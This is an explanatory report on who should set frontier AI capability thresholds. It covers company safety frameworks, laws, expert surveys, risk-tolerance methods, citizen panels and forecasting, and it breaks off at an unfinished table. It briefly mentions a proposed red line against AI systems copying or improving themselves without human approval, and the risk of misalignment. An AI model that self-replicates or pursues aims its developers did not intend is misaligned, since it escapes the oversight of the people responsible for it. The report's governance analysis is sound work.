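# Whose judgments should set AI capability thresholds, and how to weight them

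## What capability thresholds are and who sets them now

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers safeguards, a pause or a refusal to release. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, set these thresholds in published safety frameworks. They test new models against the thresholds and plan precautions for when a model reaches one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The thresholds mostly concern help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

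Setting a capability threshold requires judgment as well as test results. A test may show that a model troubleshoots laboratory work better than a graduate student, but people still have to estimate how much more likely that makes an attack and decide whether the increase is too large. Today most of those people work for the company that built the model. A safety institute that wants to set its own threshold, or check a company's, has to choose whose estimates to collect and how much weight to give each.

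### Compute, capability and harm

Computation is the easiest quantity to limit. A compute threshold is a limit on the computing used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. Developers can measure it early, but it is an imperfect predictor of what a model can do and a worse predictor of harm.

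A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Older industries have many of them. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given sum in damage. Some proposals give only a severity, without the probability that a full risk threshold would need. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which Anthropic suggested blocking models only above $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious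 injuries.

A red line is a capability that the people setting it consider unacceptable whatever the safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes its examples from a 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, who proposed, among other things, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. People across the field use these terms loosely. OpenAI's first framework called levels of capability "risk thresholds", and some writers include the matching safeguards in the definition of a capability threshold.

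Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but it does not explain "significantly". The word refers to uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm, or in the harm caused, from using an AI system. Two biologists could agree on every result of a trial and still disagree about whether the help was significant.

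Another threshold in the same policy, for AI that automates AI research, includes numbers, but applying it still requires an estimate. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Dramatic acceleration means that the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress, and that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Twice that rate fits two years of progress into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold growth. But the normal rate is defined as the rate without significant help from AI, and someone has to estimate it because nobody can observe it by the time the question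 matters.

### Why capability stands in for risk

Companies base thresholds on capabilities because they can test for them. Harm from frontier AI starts from what a model can do, though many abilities have both good and bad uses: a system that helps chemists find medicines may also help terrorists find toxins. Harm is much harder to forecast than capability. Airlines have decades of crash records and engineers who understand how aircraft fail, but frontier AI has little such history and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and are easier for developers to measure than risk.

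Koessler and colleagues point out that risk depends not only on a model's capabilities but also on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. The same test score can therefore mean little danger in one year and a good deal in another. They propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold based on how much risk it will tolerate, which is a question of values. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to work out the level of capability at which risk would exceed the threshold without added safeguards. Decision-makers would then rely mainly on the capability threshold, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision.

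The procedure is sensible, and it needs human estimates at nearly every step. Koessler and colleagues also complained in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to a disaster and thought too little about how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because an attacker may never gain access to the model or may fail for unrelated reasons. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still find no stable scientific consensus and say that some of the industry's emerging safety practices fit badly with established risk management.

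After a threshold is set, someone still has to judge whether a model has crossed it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the top level of its cybersecurity scale. The company based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

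Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy updates page that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company declared the threshold met because of its own forecast for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, fell short, though it said this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the research is heading.

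### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic's policy is unusually explicit about who makes these decisions. In-house specialists draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose much of the same risk.

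Outsiders have a smaller part. Anthropic must bring in at least one external reviewer when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They cannot veto a decision, but Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

The commitments attached to thresholds have also changed, so a threshold's wording alone may not show how much a company has promised to do when a model crosses it. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow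 alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It does promise to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, including one that clarified the AI research threshold and another that revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

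Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that capability at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and capability at the Critical level could open new ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on version 2, reports that High biological or chemical capability brings security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse, while High self-improvement capability brings security controls only. The post adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses at the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework while it was deciding whether Astra had crossed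 a capability threshold.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and updated it in 2025. The framework also uses capability thresholds, called critical capability levels.

### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly asked companies to set and publish thresholds. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the points at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those points by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the system.

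GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under the EU act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), under which signatories define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California also requires incident reports within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers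 with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

None of these instruments specifies the level of capability at which a developer must act, so the developer still chooses it. Developers' terms can also differ from the law's. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its own plain sense, which covers dangers such as existential threats, and addresses SB 53's statutory definition in separate documents.

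National safety institutes test models and publish technical guidance. Britain's was among the first, in 2023. They give companies outside evidence, sometimes before a model's release, but the company still makes the decision unless a law gives that power to someone else. Anthropic itself argues in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

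### What experts think of the arrangement

In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked specialists who should set thresholds. They invited 268 members of the expert network of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A parallel public consultation, with six open questions on the OECD's AI website, drew 45 participants.

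Respondents rejected the present arrangement, in which AI companies alone set thresholds. That statement had the lowest mean score of all 98, at −1.43. Leaving companies in charge now and handing over to governments later scored −1.03, and having governments alone set thresholds scored −0.42. Respondents were neutral on a division of labour between governments and companies, at −0.03. They favoured panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, at 1.08.

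The other answers suggest why. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest mean in the survey, 1.56. Respondents still supported using companies as a source of information. Support for input was 1.43 for academic and research institutions, 1.12 for AI companies, 1.04 for the people most affected, and 0.66 for the general public. Some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

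There was less agreement on how to set thresholds. Respondents favored basing capability thresholds on threat models, which trace how a capability could lead to harm (1.05), over studies of human uplift (0.61) or risk thresholds (0.54). They supported expert opinion (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) about equally as ways to set risk thresholds. The proposal that breaching a risk threshold should automatically block a release scored 0.00. One participant in the consultation complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

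Private-sector respondents differed from other respondents on several points. The table gives each group's mean agreement on the five where Schuett and colleagues report the widest gaps.

| Statement | Private sector | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models, whose weights anyone can download | −0.417 | 0.515 |
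| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
| Limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |

The people closest to the tests worried least about their limits. They may know the tests better, or they may have more to lose from doubts about them, and the survey can't separate these explanations. The private-sector group was also small, with about 25 people (21.6% of those who described themselves), and wasn't drawn specifically from frontier developers.

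Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. Every question was optional, and the number of answers per statement fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. Respondents may have interpreted terms such as "future-proof" and "enforceable" differently. The questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, which may have encouraged respondents to assume that they are. The answers also predate both SB 53 coming into force and all of the current company frameworks. A more serious limit for an institute is that the survey measured whom experts would trust to set a threshold, not whether a mixed panel would estimate the danger more accurately than a company's own staff.

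### Some terms for collecting judgments

Researchers who study expert judgment use the term "judge" for anyone whose estimate an institute collects. A judge can be a developer, a virologist, a forecaster, a member of an affected community or an AI model.

A single number doesn't show how unsure a judge is, so organisers often ask for quantiles. A quantile is a value that the judge thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Suppose a judge is estimating how many percentage points a model adds to a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory procedure. She might give 2 points as her 5% quantile, 8 as her 50% quantile and 30 as her 95% quantile. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2, a 50% chance that it is below 8, and a 5% chance that it is above 30.

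Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. If a judge gives 5% and 95% quantiles for 100 questions and is well calibrated, about 90 of the true values will fall between them. If only 50 do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident.

A weight is the share of the combined result given to one judge's answer, and a linear pool is the weighted average of the judges' probabilities. If three judges put the chance that a model gives novices dangerous help at 2%, 10% and 30%, the pool is 14% with equal weights. If the institute trusts the first judge most and assigns weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the pool drops to 10%. If the institute had decided beforehand to demand safeguards above 12%, the developer would have to add them under the equal weights but not under the unequal ones.

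## Separating what is acceptable from what is likely

In the example of the three judges, the institute required safeguards when the chance of dangerous help exceeded 12%. That threshold expresses a risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society or organisation is willing to accept. The judges' knowledge of models and laboratories can't explain why it is 12% rather than 2% or 40%, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about it. If an institute only asks its judges where the threshold should be, their answers will mix their beliefs about the danger with their willingness to accept it, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

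### One threshold, four questions

A capability threshold depends on how much harm is tolerable, how capability translates into harm, how testers measure the capability, and how much safety margin to leave. Suppose an institute is setting a threshold for models that help novices make a biological weapon. The numbers in this example are invented.

A legislature first sets the risk tolerance by deciding that releasing one model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 or more people.

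Specialists then build a risk model. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe this as tracing the causal paths from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. Here the specialists estimate that two novices a year make a serious attempt, and that one completed weapon in 200 leads to an attack on that scale. Each percentage point that a model adds to a novice's chance of completing a weapon therefore adds 2 × 0.01 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000, to the yearly chance of an attack. The tolerance is ten times that, so the limit is an uplift of 10 percentage points. No single group has all the knowledge needed for these estimates. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers.

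Testers cannot run a trial with a real weapon, so they choose a harmless laboratory procedure that takes similar skill. They give 100 novices the model and another 100 only the internet. Twelve succeed with the model and five without it, an uplift of 7 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, which is roughly the range of true uplifts that fit the result. Evaluation specialists can judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and laboratory scientists can judge whether the procedure is a fair substitute for the real task.

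The 7-point estimate is under the limit, but the top of the interval is over it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a developer could compare either figure with the threshold. They recommend a margin, especially for open models, and give the example of a line halfway to the ability of a human expert. The EU's code of practice also requires a margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, that margin has to cover improvements made after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's ability, and safeguards that users get around, yet company frameworks often leave the margin out. If the institute halves its limit to 5 points, the 7-point estimate is over the limit and this model needs safeguards.

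| Question | Answer in the example | Who should answer | Can organisers score the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm is tolerable? | At most 1 in 1,000 a year added | People with standing: legislators, regulators, those who bear the risk | No |
| How does capability translate into harm? | 1 in 10,000 a year for each point of uplift | Biosecurity specialists, intelligence analysts, forecasters, people with local knowledge | Yes, on related questions with known answers |
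| How do testers measure the capability? | 7 points, interval −1 to 15 | Evaluation specialists, developers, laboratory scientists | Yes, against later and better tests |
| How much margin? | Half the limit | Specialists on the likely size of errors; those who set the tolerance on how bad each error would be | Only the part about errors |

Suppose two judges both want a limit of 1 point instead of 10. The first accepts the risk model but would tolerate a risk of only 1 in 10,000 a year. The second accepts the tolerance but expects 20 attempts a year instead of two. Better intelligence about attempts could give the second judge, but not the first, a reason to change the limit. An institute that recorded only "1 point" from each would think they agreed.

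The split also keeps caution from compounding unnoticed. If the specialists, to be safe, double both the number of attempts and the share of weapons that lead to an attack, the limit falls from 10 points to 2.5. Halving it again for the margin gives 1.25, which is eight times as strict as their best estimates imply, even though nobody decided it should be. Specialists should give their best estimates with honest ranges, and the institute should put its caution into the margin, where others can see it and argue about it.

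### Why accuracy can't weight a tolerance

Organisers can score a factual judgment once the outcome of that question, or of similar ones, is known. For example, they can ask judges to predict how novices will do in a trial that is still running, then give more weight to those who come close. They can't score a judgment about how much risk is acceptable this way, because there is no true value to compare it with. A forecaster who predicted last year's cyberattacks has not shown how many deaths would be acceptable in exchange for faster drug research. If the institute applied accuracy weights to the whole threshold, it would leave a political decision largely to the best forecasters.

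The risk people will tolerate depends partly on what they believe about the facts. Someone may accept a higher risk because she expects AI to cure her disease, and that expectation is a forecast. Organisers can inform these judgments without giving anyone's values more weight. They can give every participant the same estimate of the benefits, including its uncertainty, and ask again what risk they would accept. They can also check that participants know 1 in 10,000 is a bigger risk than 1 in a million.

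Technical measurements also involve value judgments. Many companies measure marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, or a competitor's. If every developer compares its new model with the latest one on the market, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising. In the example, giving the comparison group a rival's chatbot might shrink the uplift from 7 points to 1. The choice of baseline partly determines how much risk is tolerated, so the people who set the tolerance should choose the baseline.

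Whoever sets a limit should also decide how many kinds of harm it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million, then replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. An institute that sets a separate limit for each route to a biological attack may accept far more total risk than it meant to. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD warned that expressing a threshold as a number can hide how much of it is a value judgment.

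### Who should decide how much harm is tolerable

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Most of the people harmed by a biological attack or a cyberattack are not the developer's customers, so a company that sets its own limit weighs its own gains against other people's losses. Regulators have better incentives and act for the public. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, rather than the airlines or manufacturers.

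Trading lives against benefits is a political choice, so there is a case for leaving it to legislators, whom voters can remove, rather than to unelected regulators. But legislatures seldom set numbers themselves. In 1974, the British Parliament required employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and left the figures to the regulator. A workable division for AI would have the regulator propose a number with its reasons and the legislature approve it.

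Others would give more say to the people who bear the risk, since they are the ones who could be killed and nobody else can consent for them. Raman and colleagues want developers and governments to involve vulnerable groups directly. They point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. A widely available model can also harm people abroad, whom a national legislature does not represent.

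The argument for letting developers set thresholds is mainly practical. They know the benefits and the cost of safeguards better than anyone, and they have to make decisions about their next model even if no government has acted. Koessler and colleagues accept that companies should define risk thresholds where regulators have not. Raman and colleagues reply that industry can't be left to set them alone, and cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

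The developers' argument supports consulting them, but not letting them help decide how much risk other people should bear. An institute should use their evidence on benefits and costs, but take its risk tolerance from a public body. Until a public body sets one, the institute can publish a tolerance clearly labelled as provisional.

### What companies have said they will tolerate

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On defining the level of risk they would tolerate, every company scored below 10% except Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%).

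None of the 12 stated a tolerance as both a probability and a severity, though several gave a severity alone. xAI's framework referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI's bar is more than ten times higher in people and more than a hundred times higher in money, and neither company said how likely such an event would have to be before it stopped a release. Anthropic's confidential draft set a $1 billion limit, also without a probability. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

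No company documented how it set its risk tolerance, and almost none described seeking outside guidance or public input. None gave reasons in advance to expect that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the remaining risk below a stated level.

Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company that deliberates carefully in private but publishes a terse framework would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write one of the 12 frameworks, for the Emirati company G42. Anthropic, for one, has revised its framework several times since the study. Still, outsiders can't check a risk tolerance that a company keeps private, and without a risk tolerance nobody can tell whether a revised threshold reflects new evidence about danger or a greater willingness to accept it.

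### How older industries found a tolerable level

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they tolerate. He compared the death rates of activities such as flying, driving and hunting with estimates of their benefits. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them. This method, known as revealed preferences, assumes that people knew the risks and had real alternatives, and that society approves of whatever it has put up with. Almost nobody chooses to be exposed to an AI-assisted attack, so Starr's result would place AI misuse among the risks with the strictest limits. But AI has no long record of accepted risk, and the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed were on average neutral about using revealed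 preferences for AI, with a mean of −0.02.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of an Oregon civic group and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how safe each ought to be. Participants thought most current risks were too high, which undercuts the idea that existing levels show what people accept. They would tolerate more risk for greater benefits, but wanted stricter limits on dangers that were involuntary, unfamiliar or hard to control. Stated preferences are an imperfect guide too, because people rarely have a settled view on a risk of 1 in 10,000, and their answers change with the wording of the question.

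*The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets two limits on risk, one much lower than the other. Above the upper limit, the operator must cut the risk or stop. Below the lower limit, the regulator requires nothing more. Between them, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. "Tolerable" here means that people live with a risk for its benefits and expect someone to keep it under control. Critics call the middle band vague, and Koessler and colleagues report complaints that it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

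The bands would suit AI better than a single line, because an uncertain estimate can fall in the middle without forcing an all-or-nothing decision. In the biological example, an institute might ask for nothing extra below 1 point of uplift, refuse release above 10, and between 1 and 10 require every safeguard whose cost is not grossly out of proportion. Schuett and colleagues' respondents supported an upper limit (1.25), a lower limit (0.91) and the cost test in between (0.90), but opposed having only a single limit for unacceptable risk (−0.67).

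Many regulators have copied their risk limits from one another. Koessler and colleagues found that several cap an individual's risk of death at one in a million per year. Shipping regulators instead estimated how much benefit aviation delivers per death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would leave out much of AI's benefit, since a scientific discovery may save many lives and earn its developer little.

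### Limits that tighten with the number of deaths

Some regulators set a lower permitted frequency for bigger accidents. The Dutch line allows an accident that kills N or more people at most 0.001/N² times a year, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare. The last column of the table shows a line that starts from the same point, but its permitted frequency falls only in proportion to the number of deaths.

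| Deaths (N) | Dutch limit per year | Limit that tightens only in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |

For an accident that kills 100,000 people, the Dutch limit is 10,000 times stricter than the proportional one. The difference reflects a value judgment that one enormous disaster is worse than many small accidents that kill as many people in total. Countries differ widely on such judgments. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the Dutch formula sets a limit of one in a billion a year. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was also one in a billion, while the British limit for transporting dangerous substances was 1 in 10,000.

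The Dutch numbers do not carry over to AI. In the biological example, the legislature tolerated an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for attacks with at least 100 deaths. The Dutch limit is 10,000 times stricter, so it would cut the permitted uplift from 10 percentage points to 0.001, or one extra success among 100,000 novices, which a trial of 200 people could not detect. For 100,000 deaths, the Dutch limit would be one event in 10 trillion years, about 700 times the age of the universe. The chance that the specialists overlooked a route to disaster is far greater than that, so a developer that reported meeting the limit would be describing its own calculation rather than the actual risk.

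It is also unclear what the limit should apply to. A chemical plant has a fixed site and a countable number of neighbours, but a model may run anywhere in the world. If 20 models a year each reach the limit, the total is 20 times the limit, so a legislature has to say whether the limit applies to a model, a company or the whole industry. It also has to choose a period. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 12-month period would fit the business year but miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

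The shape of the line is more useful than its numbers. An institute can ask a legislature or a public panel how much worse one disaster that kills 100,000 people is than 10,000 accidents that kill ten people each, then apply the answer at scales where specialists can roughly estimate probabilities. For larger disasters, it would do better to name capabilities it will not allow than to claim a probability nobody can check.

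### Who counts as affected

Older industries could define the affected community by distance from a site. The US nuclear regulator's goals, for example, cover individual risk within one mile of a plant and risk to the wider population within 50 miles. An engineered disease could reach anyone, so the affected community is nearly everyone. A cyberattack does more harm to some people, such as patients of hospitals with old computer systems, than to others. Some people are also more vulnerable at the same exposure, which is why US rules for oil and gas facilities are stricter near schools, hospitals and prisons.

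When safeguards make a model refuse a biologist's legitimate questions, the biologist loses something, and so does a patient waiting for her results. A panel drawn only from people at risk of attack would leave out both. A reasonable design starts with a random sample of the public, adds members from groups that specialists consider more exposed or more vulnerable, and reserves some places for people who would lose from restrictions. Future generations can't attend, so an institute can at most ask someone to argue for them.

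### What surveys have found about AI

A survey of 933 Australians comes closer than most to measuring what level of AI risk people would tolerate. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life.

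These answers are hard to reconcile. Noetel puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times that, yet up to half the sample was prepared to consider it when the question included large benefits. Unless most of them were undecided, many people asked for airline-level safety and then accepted a far higher risk. The "4,000 times" in the headline also depends on how one converts between a risk per flight and a risk by 2100. Noetel wrote the article to argue for AI-specific regulation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to November 2025, before the AI advances and incidents of 2026. The survey is good evidence that Australians want much more caution than they think they are getting, but an institute could not derive a specific risk limit from it.

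Other polls measure worry or trust. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These results are relevant to who should set the limit, but they don't show where it should be.

### Deliberation, and what the sheep farmers knew

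A deliberative panel gives people time to form a view before they vote. Organisers choose members by lot, brief them with material that opposing sides have checked, and have them question specialists and talk in small groups. In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. After about a month of study and a final weekend together, 59.5% voted yes, and the government finished the reactors. The panel answered a yes-or-no question about a known technology, which is easier than choosing a probability for a new one. But it does show that ordinary people can work through a technical dispute and reach a decision that a government will follow.

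*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Research Council, proposed combining such panels with expert work in an "analytic-deliberative process". Analysis means answering factual questions with methods that others can check. Deliberation means that officials, specialists and affected people discuss what matters and what the results imply. The process alternates between the two. Affected people help decide which harms the analysts study, the analysts report back, and the discussion may lead them to study something else. For an AI threshold, a panel might ask the specialists to count long-term illness as well as deaths, see how that changes the estimated harm, and only then discuss a tolerance. The process takes time, and a well-funded participant can steer the agenda, so an institute should run it before a particular model is waiting for release.

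Affected people may also know facts that the specialists lack. The sociologist Brian Wynne described one case in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the government banned the movement and sale of sheep there. Its scientists expected the ban to last three weeks because they thought the soil would soon lock the caesium away, as clay soils do. But in the hills' acid, peaty soils, the caesium stayed available to plants, and sheep kept eating it. Some restrictions lasted until 2012.

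The farmers knew how much the ground varied over short distances and how their sheep grazed it. When scientists fenced sheep into plots to test a mineral that might bind the caesium, the farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later abandoned the experiment, for much the same reasons the farmers had given.

The Cumbrian farmers had factual knowledge about how a hazard becomes a harm, which is separate from the question of how much radiation is tolerable. Such knowledge belongs in the risk model, where organisers can test it like any other judge's. For AI, a hospital's computer staff may know which machines they can't update, and a laboratory technician may know which step in a procedure beginners fail at. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists of science, later argued that the farmers were experts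 without certificates. That supports seeking out people with relevant experience, but not assuming that everyone who lives near a hazard understands it.

### Combining values

Panel members will still disagree at the end, and the rule for combining their answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose five members each name the largest increase in the yearly chance of a 100-death attack that they would accept from a model: zero, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 500, almost entirely because of the member who would accept 1 in 100. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 100,000. It is the better default because it stays the same even if the most tolerant member exaggerates.

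The result of a vote depends on which limit is proposed. A limit of 1 in 10,000 gets two votes out of five, and a limit of 1 in a million gets four. If the rules require a four-fifths majority to accept a risk, the limit is 1 in a million, ten times stricter than the median. An institute might want this rule for irreversible harms, since a simple majority could otherwise impose the risk on everyone else.

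Weighting by exposure gives more say to people who face more risk. If the two most cautious members face the greatest danger and count double, the weighted median also moves to 1 in a million. The idea is attractive where exposure differs, as with a hospital that depends on vulnerable software. But exposure has to be estimated, so the specialists who estimate it would decide how many votes each person gets. People who stand to benefit more could also claim extra weight on the same grounds. A simpler protection is to count everyone equally and cap the risk to any one group, as British regulators do when they limit the risk to an individual as well as to society. The institute should publish the spread of answers along with the median, so the legislature can see how many people would be dissatisfied with the chosen limit.

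## What developers, specialists and forecasters have got right and wrong

The factual estimates behind a threshold turn out right or wrong, whereas a panel's risk tolerance has no true value to check it against. A fair number of predictions about AI can now be compared with what happened. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and later scores them. It usually compares specialists in the relevant field with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Developers rarely take part as a separate group, so their record is much harder to check.

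### What each group knows

Developers can test a model months before its release, with its safeguards switched off. They also see how AI changes their own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Estimating how far AI has automated AI research requires figures like these, which outsiders have only if the company publishes them.

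Specialists know the hazard. A virologist knows which parts of a laboratory project beginners fail at, and can often tell that a plausible plan would not work. Superforecasters usually know none of this at the start, but they are skilled at estimating probabilities. They ask how often similar things have happened, adjust for the details of the case and revise when new evidence arrives.

### Forecasts of what models can do

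In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI performance. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred.

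| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
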